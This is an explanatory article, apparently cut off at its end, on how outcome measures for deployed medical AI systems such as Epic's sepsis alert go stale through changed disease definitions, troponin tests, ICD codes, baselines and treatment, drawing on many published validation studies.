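# Stale outcome measures in the monitoring of deployed AI systems

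## What is an outcome measure, and what does it mean for one to go stale?

An outcome measure is the standard people use to judge an AI system in use. Most of the evidence on how these measures become outdated comes from medicine. When a hospital deploys a prediction system, it usually defines the measure at the same time by choosing an event the system should predict, a rule for deciding who had the event, a statistic, and something to compare the statistic with. The system may then run for years while doctors adopt new tests and treatments, committees rewrite disease criteria, and the mix of patients changes. A measure is stale when it no longer tracks what the hospital chose it to track. Its score can fall while the system works as well as it did at the start, or hold steady while the system becomes less useful.

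### The parts of an outcome measure

A hospital sepsis alert will serve as a running example. Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a US maker of electronic health records, supplies a model that reads each patient's record every 15 minutes and produces a score from 0 to 100. When the score passes a level the hospital has set, staff get an alert. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the model's second version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems.

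Hospitals want sepsis alerts to reduce deaths, but Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure that. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a 2024 meta-analysis, pooled 18 studies of various alert systems and found that the risk of death was about 19% lower where hospitals had introduced one. The studies still had to define which deaths to count. Eleven counted deaths in hospital, four counted deaths within 28 days and two within 30.

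The outcome definition is the rule for deciding whether a patient counts as having had sepsis, and from what moment. Wong and colleagues used Sepsis-3, a set of consensus criteria from 2016. Under their version, a patient had sepsis if clinicians ordered a culture of a body fluid and gave at least two doses of antibiotics at around the same time, and the patient's score on a standard scale of organ failure worsened by two points or more. The resulting yes or no is the label, which researchers check the prediction against.

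The labels come from the orders, doses and laboratory results in the electronic record. As Wong and colleagues acknowledge, this means a patient with sepsis whom nobody cultured or treated is labeled "no".

The researchers' main metric was the AUROC, which measures how well the scores rank patients. They set the alert threshold at each site to the score at which the model flagged 60% of sepsis cases. This threshold ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, although the product was nominally the same. They compared the model with its first version and with clinicians, treating the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test as the moment clinicians recognized sepsis.

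### The basic metrics

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the same Epic model on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area without showing clinicians its output. The table below shows how the stays divide at an alert threshold of 25. The "no sepsis" column is approximate because it is calculated from the published percentages.

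| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 650 | 3,832 | 4,482 |
| No alert | 399 | 27,070 | 27,469 |
| Total | 1,049 | 30,902 | 31,951 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flagged, which was 62% (650 of 1,049). Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that were true cases, which was 14.5% (650 of 4,482), or about six false alerts for every true one. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that sensitivity is calculated among patients who have the outcome, which nobody knows at the time of the prediction, whereas PPV is calculated among patients with an alert, which the nurse does know about. PPV also depends heavily on how common the event is. If sepsis were half as common in Boston, and the alert just as good at separating the sick from the well,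 PPV would drop to about 8%.

Calculating the AUROC requires the full range of scores, not just the table. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the event scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Tuttle and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.86. Because only the ranking matters, dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged. Van Calster and colleagues add that no AUROC value shows that a model is useful, because it doesn't account for the harm of each kind of error. For the same reason, they want doctors to set alert thresholds on medical grounds. For instance, operating on everyone with a cancer risk above 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one.

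Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and what happens. For example, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk should have the event. The simplest check is the observed-to-expected ratio, the number of events that occurred divided by the number the model predicted. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with an ovarian cancer model developed on patients from 1999 to 2012. Among 894 women from 2015 to 2019, there were 434 malignant tumours and the ratio was 1.23, so the model had predicted about 353. Its AUROC was still 0.91, which means it ranked the women well, but it underestimated their risk on average. Epic's sepsis score is not a probability, so a hospital cannot compute the ratio from it directly.

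### How each part goes out of date

Any one of these parts can go out of date while the model and the rest of the measure stay as they were.

An outcome measure can go stale when the aim behind it changes. In July 2024 US hospitals ran short of blood culture bottles, and many began to save them for patients whose treatment might depend on the result. SEP-1, the federal quality measure for sepsis care, still failed any case without timely blood cultures. At two hospitals of one Nebraska health system, the pass rate fell from 51.1% to 41.1%, as Ryder, Cawcutt and colleagues (2026) report in *Are SEP-1 and blood culture stewardship at odds?*. Two physicians then reviewed 16 failed cases in which staff had taken no blood culture, 12 of them because of the shortage, and judged that a positive result might have changed treatment in only two. The sample is small, and nobody can be sure in hindsight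 what a missing culture would have shown. Still, at least part of the drop came from a rule that no longer matched what the hospitals were trying to do. SEP-1 grades hospital staff, not software, but the same problem could arise in monitoring a sepsis alert.

The shortage also made blood culture data less reliable. *Changes in observed bloodstream infection epidemiology during a single-set blood culture restriction* (2026) links the limits on culturing to a decline in detected bloodstream infections and a shift in which organisms laboratories found. The Sepsis-3 rule requires a culture order, so if nobody orders any culture for a septic patient, a correct alert for that patient is recorded as a false alarm.

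Several definitions of sepsis are in use. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) evaluated one unchanged model against three of them and got AUROCs from 0.85 to 0.94.

A metric goes out of date when people start to use the output differently. The AUROC of 0.86 in Boston was calculated from one score per hospital stay. When Tuttle and colleagues judged every prediction separately, the AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. They argue that the per-stay figure is also biased upwards, because choosing which score to count requires knowing when sepsis began. A per-stay figure may be adequate for a hospital that uses the score to put patients on a watchlist. If that hospital later sends every alert to a nurse's phone, the metric it chose at launch will badly understate the nurses'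 burden.

In 2020, the alert threshold for Epic's sepsis model stopped matching the number of alerts that staff could handle. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from the model's first version at a fixed threshold of 6. Between three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case, the share of patients setting off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of Michigan paused its alerts after nurses reported too many. The study did not check whether the alerts were correct, and some of the rise reflects a hospital population that was sicker once elective surgery had stopped.

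The baseline that an outcome is compared with can also go stale. *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality* (Shappell, Klompas and colleagues, 2023) covered five Massachusetts hospitals from March 2020 to November 2022. Mortality from COVID-related sepsis fell from 33.4% in the first quarter to 14.9% in the last, while mortality from presumed bacterial sepsis stayed at about 14.5%. A hospital that launched an alert in spring 2020 and kept that spring as its baseline would probably have seen mortality from COVID-related sepsis fall by about half, whether or not the alert was useful.

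### Three kinds of drift

Statisticians call such changes drift. They write X for the inputs to a model, y for the label, and P for a probability distribution. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, set out the consensus of a working group that the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency hosted. They compare an earlier batch of data with a later one and distinguish three cases:

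- *Covariate drift* is a change in P(X), the inputs. In one evaluation, a software update to a mammography scanner altered the images slightly, and an unchanged AI system recalled three times as many women.
- *Target drift* is a change in P(y), the frequency of the outcome. A pandemic can make pneumonia more common, or hospitals can apply an existing definition differently.
- *Concept drift* is a change in P(y|X), the probability of the outcome given the inputs. Two patients with identical records, a few years apart, would have different chances of getting the label "yes".

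In this scheme, concept drift includes revised diagnostic criteria, such as a new blood-sugar cut-off for diabetes. It also includes changes of coding system, and the group's example is the move from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases. Rotalinti and colleagues classify inconsistency among human annotators or labelling software as concept drift too, but they classify differences in how hospitals assign a label, such as sepsis, as target drift.

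That split is partly a matter of convention. The overall frequency of the outcome, P(y), is the sum of P(y|X) times P(X) over all kinds of patient. If the mix of patients stays the same and P(y) changes, P(y|X) must have changed too, so any relabelling that changes the number of cases is both kinds of drift. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the stricter definitions common in machine learning, where concept drift means that P(y|X) changes and P(X) does not. Under those definitions, narrowing what counts as a disease is concept drift, because it changes the labels but not the patients. The UK group also classes a changed alert threshold as concept drift, which fits its own formula poorly, since moving the threshold changes neither the patients nor their labels.

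### One fall, two possible causes

The y in all three formulas is the label, which is only a record of the illness. A measure goes stale when the label, or another part of the measure, no longer reflects what the hospital wanted to know. This is different from a model failure, in which the model's scores no longer match the patients' real condition. A metric computed from the scores and labels in the hospital's database can't separate the two problems.

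In the Boston table, a changed outcome definition can produce exactly the same numbers as a broken data feed. Suppose that a new definition drops 200 of the 650 sepsis cases that the alert had caught and adds 200 patients whom the alert had passed over. True alerts fall to 450, missed cases rise to 599, sensitivity falls from 62% to 43%, and PPV falls from 14.5% to 10%, although the model has not changed. Now suppose that the definition stays the same but a laboratory feed breaks, so that the model misses 200 cases it used to catch and flags 200 patients who are not septic. The resulting table is identical in every cell to the one in the first case. The frequency of sepsis remains 3.3% in both cases, so a monitor that tracked only P(y) would detect neither change.

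Rotalinti and colleagues write in a note to their taxonomy that a drop in accuracy can signal drift, but that covariate and target drift can produce the same drop as concept drift. To find the cause, someone has to check evidence other than the score, for example by rereading patients' charts.

The remedy depends on the cause. A broken data feed needs repair. Under concept drift, Rotalinti and colleagues recommend updating or recalibrating the model, which is sound advice when the new labels are better than the old ones but not when they are worse. For example, a sepsis model retrained on records from a blood culture shortage would learn, in part, to predict which patients still got a culture.

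### What systems are judged on at launch

A system's exposure to these problems depends on what its makers originally measured. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, reviewed every AI-enabled device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised up to 5 December 2025. They searched PubMed for published studies of patient outcomes and followed links from the FDA's public summaries to registered trials. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices, or 2.5%, had a registered trial.

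The reviewers then sorted those 34 devices by primary endpoint. Three had a patient-centred endpoint, a category that included death, major illness such as stroke, hospital readmission, quality of life and daily functioning. Another three had process endpoints such as workflow efficiency. The remaining 28 had diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate outcome, meaning something researchers measure because they think it stands for what matters to patients.

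Three is probably an undercount, because the review relied on public sources, some FDA summaries were inaccessible, and a trial that a university registered after clearance might leave no link in the summary. The review also did not compare these devices with non-AI devices, so the gap may not be specific to AI. Still, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), an earlier review, found similarly sparse evidence. Of the 691 devices it covers, all cleared up to 2023, six reported data from a randomised trial and three reported patient outcomes. The usual route to market, the FDA's 510(k) pathway, helps explain this. It requires a maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which often doesn't take a new clinical trial.

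Most measures used at launch, then, are accuracy measures that stand in for outcomes. They measure accuracy against a label, so they inherit any weakness in the label's definition or in the tests clinicians order and the codes they enter. A count of deaths is less exposed to these weaknesses, though the COVID figures from Massachusetts show that the baseline it is compared with can still mislead. Using accuracy as a stand-in also assumes that better predictions lead to better care, and a change in treatment can make that assumption false without changing the accuracy score. Few makers have committed to checking their tools after deployment; Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for such surveillance.

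## What happens when a disease definition, test or code changes?

Medical committees revise the disease definitions used to label a model's data, laboratories adopt more sensitive tests, and governments replace the codes hospitals use to record diagnoses. Any of these changes can raise or lower a model's score even when neither the patients nor the model has changed.

### One model, three definitions of sepsis

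Dutta and colleagues varied the definition and kept everything else the same. They followed version 2 of Epic's sepsis model through 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, between March and August 2024. The health system had trained the model on Sepsis-3 labels from 2023 and did not alter it during the study. Clinicians could not see the scores, so the scores could not affect care. The researchers then labelled the same encounters under three definitions, each with its own purpose:

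- *Sepsis-3* is the usual choice for research and for building models. The committee behind it wanted to predict which patients with a suspected infection would do badly, and its criteria for infection are fairly loose.
- *SEP-1* is the definition under which US hospitals report the quality of their sepsis care. In the researchers' computerised version, sepsis begins when a patient has organ dysfunction and at least two signs of body-wide inflammation, such as fever or a fast heartbeat.
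- *Adult Sepsis Event* comes from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which designed it for tracking sepsis across the population. It requires sustained antibiotic treatment alongside organ dysfunction, which filters out patients whose doctors suspected an infection and soon ruled it out.

| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
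| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| The same area, as a multiple of guessing | 8 | 13 | 6 |
| PPV at a balanced threshold | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median warning before onset | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

A precision-recall curve plots the PPV (precision) against the sensitivity (recall) as the alert threshold falls. The area under the curve is roughly the average PPV over all levels of sensitivity. Random guessing gives an area equal to the share of patients with the event, which is 0.029 under Sepsis-3 and 0.012 under SEP-1.

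The model had its highest AUROC under SEP-1 but its highest precision-recall area under Sepsis-3, and Dutta and colleagues name Sepsis-3 as the best in their summary. The rankings differ because the precision-recall area depends on PPV, which, unlike AUROC, falls as cases become rarer. Under Sepsis-3, the alert caught 82.4% of cases and wrongly flagged 19.3% of other encounters. At SEP-1's lower incidence, the same rates would have given a PPV of about 5%. The actual PPV was 6.8%, so the model separated SEP-1 cases from the rest somewhat better, but not by enough to make up for their rarity. SEP-1 cases were probably easier to pick out because the vital signs and laboratory results that define them are also among the model's inputs.

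If a hospital switched from Sepsis-3 to SEP-1, the model's AUROC would rise from 0.89 to 0.94 and its PPV would fall from 11.4% to 6.8%. Staff would conclude that the model had improved if they tracked AUROC, or that it had got worse if they tracked PPV.

The gap between definitions also depends on which patients are included in the test. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and very few of those patients had sepsis under any definition. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75 under Sepsis-3, 0.84 under SEP-1 and 0.69 under the Adult Sepsis Event, so the gap grew from 0.09 to 0.15. These results come from one health system, and the researchers checked their automated labels against only 35 patient records.

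### How Epic changed its definition

Epic released version 1 of the sepsis model in 2018. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, a physician and researcher, described how the company had built it. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Singh objected that this trained the model to predict the sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it, although an alert is meant to find the cases they miss.

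Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. Singh's group tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan, using a definition of sepsis closer to those of Medicare and the CDC, and found an AUROC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis," Singh said of Epic, without accusing the company of a mistake in its analysis.

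Another outside test suggests that the definition accounts for part of the gap. Dutta and colleagues cite a study that labelled cases by diagnosis code, much as Epic had, and found an AUROC of 0.83 for version 1. But that study took place elsewhere, and performance also varies by hospital. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports a comparison across nine hospitals and more than 800,000 encounters, in which version 1 did worse where sepsis was more common. These studies don't show how much of the gap between 0.83 and 0.63 came from the definition alone.

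Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022) reported that Epic had started work on a new model in February 2021 and changed its definition of sepsis to match the international consensus. The company trained version 2 on Sepsis-3, replaced the old regression formula with a large set of decision trees, and arranged for hospitals to train the model on their own records. Comparing the 0.63 from 2021 with the 0.89 that Dutta and colleagues found therefore means comparing different definitions, algorithms, training data and hospitals.

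Wong and colleagues scored both versions against the same definition, Sepsis-3, at the same four health systems. Version 2 did better at every site, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1, so much of the improvement is real. The comparison still favors version 2, because Epic trained only that version on Sepsis-3. That advantage may be small, because in Massachusetts version 2 had a higher AUROC under SEP-1, which it was not trained on, than under Sepsis-3, though its AUROC under the Adult Sepsis Event was lower.

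According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 of its sepsis model in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1. Two hospitals can therefore both display "the Epic sepsis score" but use models trained on different definitions of sepsis.

### When the illness begins

A disease definition also sets the time of onset, which determines which predictions came early enough to count. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, scored version 1 on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan using three cut-offs. The AUROC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, and 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics,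 fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which they treated as a sign that clinicians already suspected sepsis. Across the three cut-offs, the PPV fell from 16% to 8% and then to 5%.

In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had taken one of those steps before the patient met the criteria. Their orders go into the record that supplies the model's inputs, and version 1 used antibiotics as a predictor, so a score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. Researchers call this label leakage. An alert triggered this way counts as a correct early prediction but gives the doctor no new information.

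Leakage may not explain the whole drop, because an earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less data about each patient. In addition, the researchers used each patient's highest score. Untreated patients without sepsis had their whole hospital stay to reach a high score, but the researchers stopped counting scores early for most septic patients. That could help to explain a result below 0.5.

Version 2's performance drops less. Wong and colleagues moved the cut-off to the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, and the AUROC fell only to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found little or no loss when they counted only scores from before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotics. They conclude that performance did not degrade significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis, but under Sepsis-3 the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores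 from before the first lactate test. The area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests that the restriction also changed the mix of patients in the test.

Sepsis-3 does not say exactly when sepsis starts. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, found three readings in the research literature. Onset can be the time when organ function worsens, the time when clinicians first suspect an infection, or whichever of these comes earlier. Using intensive care records from a Boston hospital, the researchers trained three kinds of algorithm under each reading, and got these AUROCs:

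| | Organ function worsens | Clinicians suspect infection | Whichever is earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 0.832 | 0.869 | 0.829 |
| Neural network | 0.805 | 0.856 | 0.793 |
| Survival model | 0.799 | 0.844 | 0.780 |

The AUROC varied by up to 0.06 depending on the interpretation and by up to 0.05 depending on the algorithm. The weakest algorithm under the most favourable interpretation (0.844) scored higher than the strongest algorithm under the least favourable one (0.829), so someone who took those two numbers from separate papers would pick the weaker algorithm.

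Most of this effect came from which patients the researchers left out. They excluded anyone who developed sepsis within four hours of entering intensive care, and each reading put different patients in that group. When they applied the strictest exclusion to all three readings, the differences between readings shrank to at most about 0.02, less than the effect of the choice of algorithm, which was about 0.05. Definitions therefore matter more than algorithms only if the exclusions count as part of the definition. In a hospital's monitoring they usually would, because the same software labels the cases and applies the exclusions.

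### A revised organ-failure score

Sepsis-3 measures organ dysfunction with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), a score that intensive care specialists published in 1996. In October 2025 a consensus group released a successor, SOFA-2, which accounts for newer drugs and devices, changes some cut-offs and allows substitutes for missing measurements (*Validation of SOFA-2 score in sepsis and exploration of its extension*, 2026). SOFA-2 was modestly better at predicting death. *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* (2026) gives its AUROC in the original report as 0.79, against 0.77 for the old score.

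The new score changes who counts as a case. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis*, applied Sepsis-3 with each version of the score to 74,615 intensive care patients with a suspected infection in the US and the Netherlands. The two versions gave the same result for 89.6% of them, while 6.8% had sepsis only under SOFA-2 and 3.5% only under the old score. The total number of cases rose by about 7%, from 36,347 to 38,804, but about 13% of the cases under SOFA-2 were not cases under the old score.

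Most of the disagreement came from the lungs and kidneys. SOFA-2 accepts an oxygen reading from a fingertip sensor where the old score needed an arterial blood sample, and it counts high-flow oxygen and mask ventilation as advanced breathing support. It also measures urine output relative to body weight, so a heavy patient can qualify for kidney dysfunction at a volume that was adequate under the old score. SOFA-2 can also lower a patient's lung score, because it reserves the highest points for patients on advanced support, whereas the old score could give high points for poor oxygen levels alone.

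Each version of the score misses some intensive care patients at higher risk of death. Of the patients with sepsis only under SOFA-2, 9.2% died, as did 8.3% of those with sepsis only under the old score. Among patients with sepsis under neither version, 6.7% died, compared with 15.6% of those with sepsis under both.

Among patients with sepsis under both versions, SOFA-2 also changed the time of onset, moving it earlier in 23% of cases and later in 16%. A model's warning time would change for those patients even though they would still be labelled as having sepsis.

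Zhu and colleagues advise hospitals to calculate both scores until experts have validated new criteria for sepsis. Their study covered only intensive care, and in one of the three databases they identified infections partly from diagnosis codes because most hospitals there lacked culture results. They estimated how many labels would change but did not test a sepsis alert, so they could not measure how much an alert's accuracy would change.

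### A more sensitive test

The wording of a definition can stay the same while the test used to apply it improves. Damaged heart muscle releases a protein called troponin into the blood. The Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction, the international definition of a heart attack, requires a troponin level above that of 99% of a healthy reference population. Older tests could not measure such low levels precisely, so hospitals used a higher cut-off. Newer, high-sensitivity tests can measure these levels precisely.

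In *High-sensitivity troponin in the evaluation of patients with suspected acute coronary syndrome*, Shah, Anand and colleagues (2018) ran an older and a newer troponin test on blood from the same 48,282 patients at ten Scottish hospitals. The older test missed 1,771 (17%) of the 10,360 patients with heart damage, and 83% of those it missed were women. With the older test, the hospitals had used the same cut-off for men and women, either 40 or 50 nanograms per litre. The newer test had separate cut-offs of 34 for men and 16 for women.

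The increase was uneven across diagnoses. In the same trial, Chapman, Adamson and colleagues (2019), in *High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin and the Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction*, found that the newer test raised diagnoses of type 1 heart attack, which starts with a clot in a diseased artery, by 11%. Diagnoses of type 2 heart attack, in which another illness deprives the heart of oxygen, rose by 22%. Acute heart injury without signs of poor blood flow rose by 36%, and chronic injury by 43%. If a model had predicted exactly as many type 1 heart attacks as the older test found, its observed-to-expected ratio would have risen from 1 to 1.11 when the laboratory changed its test. The ratio for a similar model of chronic injury would have risen to 1.43.

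The change could be much larger for women. *High sensitivity cardiac troponin and the under-diagnosis of myocardial infarction in women* (2015) separates the effect of the test from that of the cut-off. With the older test, 11% of the women in the study had a type 1 heart attack. With the newer test and one cut-off for both sexes, 16% did, and with a separate cut-off for each sex, 22% did. The figures for men were 19%, 23% and 21%. Under the separate cut-offs, a model that matched the old labels in both sexes would predict about half of the heart attacks in women and nine-tenths of those in men. An audit would correctly report a bias against women, but that bias would have been in the labels since launch.

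The new labels may not be better for every purpose. Shah and colleagues compared the newly identified patients before and after doctors could see the new results. Within a year, 15% of the earlier group and 12% of the later group had another heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease, and after adjustment the difference was well within chance. Only a third of the newly identified patients had a type 1 heart attack. But Chapman and colleagues found that patients with any of the four diagnoses were at raised risk, with 14% to 17% having a heart attack or cardiovascular death within a year. The new labels are therefore better suited to finding people at risk than to finding people whom the standard treatment for a blocked artery will help.

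Committees have also revised the definition of a heart attack. When Chapman and colleagues switched from its third edition to its fourth, 15% of the patients they had reviewed changed category, most of them to chronic injury. The revision also gave doctors more objective criteria for type 2 heart attacks. Agreement between two independent reviewers on that diagnosis rose from 0.49 to 0.62, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

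Four cardiology societies published a fifth edition of the heart attack definition in August 2026. It replaces the numbered types with primary, secondary and procedure-related heart attacks (Nedungadi, 2026, *Top Things to Know*) and uses sex-specific troponin limits to define heart injury. Primary heart attacks include those caused by a tear or spasm in a coronary artery, which the fourth edition put under type 2, so a monitoring team can't simply rename its type 1 count. The societies have proposed matching diagnosis codes for the eleventh revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), but the European Society of Cardiology (2026) expects them to take time to come into use. Until then, a doctor may diagnose a heart attack under the new scheme and a coder may record it under the old one.

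### A new set of codes

In October 2015, US hospitals and doctors switched from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) for recording diagnoses. The number of codes rose from 14,567 to 71,486, and only 5% of the old codes had an exact counterpart. Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems*, tracked the diagnoses of more than 18 million privately insured people each month from 2010 to 2017. In the first month after the switch, 99.8% of diagnoses used the new codes. The population barely changed that month, so a sudden jump in a disease's recorded prevalence almost certainly came from the coding.

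Analysts usually group the tens of thousands of codes into categories using published tables, and the size of the jump depended on the table. No category changed by 20% or more when codes were grouped into the broad chapters of the World Health Organization's scheme, but about one in six did in two finer systems.

The number of recorded heart attacks rose overnight by 131.5% in the system that the US health department uses to adjust payments to insurers. It did not change meaningfully in a system from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a federal research body. Ellis and colleagues traced the difference to one common kind of heart attack, which shows less marked changes on an electrocardiogram. The payment system began to count it as a heart attack only in 2015, while the research agency's system had always done so. A hospital that took its labels from the payment system would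 have seen its heart attack count jump because the system had changed which cases it included.

Other jumps came from the codes themselves. Diabetes with chronic complications rose by 92.4% in the payment system, and diabetes without complications fell by 19.1%. Under the old codes, a clinician could record diabetes and low blood sugar separately, and the patient would not necessarily count as having a complication. The tenth revision has a single code for both, which the payment system treats as a complication. Many models, including Epic's sepsis model, also use diagnoses as inputs, so new codes can change the predictions and the labels at the same time.

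Sebastião, Metzger and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM coding transition*, studied 274,439 hospital stays for injury among adults aged 19 to 44 in 12 states. Recorded assaults fell and recorded unintentional injuries rose when hospitals switched to ICD-10-CM, probably partly because the new guidelines tell coders to record an injury as accidental when they don't know the intent. The share of records that gave a cause of injury also dropped, from 97.1% to 93.4% in a month, and in Nevada it dropped by almost 23 percentage points.

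Ellis and colleagues found that more than 9% of the categories in both of the finer systems also had a substantially different trend after October 2015 than before. Recorded diabetes with chronic complications jumped by 92% at the switch and was 116% above its expected level by the end of 2017. An analyst who corrected only for the initial jump would have reported a continuing rise in complications, or a model that was getting worse at predicting them.

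## What happens when treatment and the organisation of care change?

An outcome measure can become outdated even when a hospital keeps the same definitions, laboratory tests and codes. When treatment improves, fewer patients have the event that the measure counts. When care moves to other settings, some events are no longer counted.

### Better treatment and outdated expectations

An observed-to-expected ratio compares a hospital's outcomes with those expected under the care given in the years when researchers collected the model's data. Many monitoring programmes nonetheless treat a ratio below 1 as good.

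Suppose a model predicts 5% mortality for a certain mix of surgical patients, and this prediction was accurate at launch. Surgery then improves everywhere, and average mortality for the same mix falls to 3.5%.

| | Mortality | Ratio to the launch prediction (5%) | Ratio to the current average (3.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hospital | 3.5% | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Hospital A | 4.5% | 0.90 | 1.29 |
| Hospital B | 5.0% | 1.00 | 1.43 |

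Hospital A looks 10% better than expected, but its mortality is about 29% higher than its peers'. As with the COVID baseline in Massachusetts, an AI system launched in this period would appear to have caused an improvement that happened everywhere.

EuroSCORE, a formula from 1999, predicts a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) summarises its record over 317,292 British operations between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, the death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the predicted rate rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths therefore fell from 0.73 to 0.37. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so anyone tracking only that metric would have missed the problem.

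The predictions rose because surgeons were operating on older and sicker patients, which better anaesthesia and aftercare may have made them more willing to do. *Cardiac surgery in older patients*, an analysis of 15 years of UK operations, found that in-hospital mortality among people in their eighties had halved, to 4.4%. It attributes the fall to better care around the operation, but adds that these patients may also have become fitter for their age.

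Expected deaths can also rise because hospitals record more of their patients' illnesses. *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010* reports that an index of deaths relative to expected deaths fell from 112 to 85. When the researchers left patients' other illnesses out of the calculation of expected deaths, the index fell only from 108 to 89. Either patients had become sicker or hospitals had recorded more of their illnesses, and the index doesn't show which.

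Machine-learning models drift in the same way. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues describe several models, including random forests and neural networks, that were built on 2003 records from US veterans' hospitals to predict kidney injury. By 2012 the share of patients with the injury had fallen from 7.7% to 6.2%. All the models increasingly overestimated the risk, although their AUROCs stayed at roughly 0.75.

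In *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction* (2024), Dong, Sinha and colleagues trained five models on UK heart operations from 2012 to 2016 and tested them on 69,891 operations from 2017 to March 2019. All five got slightly worse on a composite of five metrics. The best model's score fell by about 0.03 in two years, to 0.716.

The ratio of observed to expected deaths can be far from 1 even when the expectations haven't aged. *Dynamics in cardiac surgery* (van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues, 2023) examined 103,404 operations in the Netherlands from 2013 to 2019 and found that EuroSCORE II, the 2012 replacement for the original formula, overestimated mortality throughout. The quarterly ratio ranged from 0.50 to 0.95, but the study found no substantial change in performance over time. The formula was too lenient for Dutch hospitals from the start,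 but it can be too strict elsewhere. *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk* (Rodríguez-Lima, Garzón-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) found more than twice as many deaths as the formula predicted at a hospital in Bogotá, 2,600 metres above sea level.

Infection control offers a clearer example of expectations becoming outdated. The CDC divides the number of infections each US hospital reports by the number that a model fitted to 2015 data predicts. *How Will My SIRs Change* (Sapiano and Donnelly, 2024) reports that the national ratio for *C. difficile*, a gut infection, fell from 0.92 in 2016 to 0.48 in 2022. A hospital with a ratio of 0.80 in 2022 would have had 20% fewer infections than predicted, but about two-thirds more than if it had matched the national ratio. The fall may not be entirely due to better prevention, because CDC's *2022 HAI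 Rebaseline Talking Points* (2024) lists changes in diagnostic testing and surveillance definitions among the reasons for replacing the 2015 baseline.

### Two models in use at Vanderbilt

Most studies of drift use research databases. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) instead used the scores that two models produced in daily use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, and compared them each month with the patients' outcomes.

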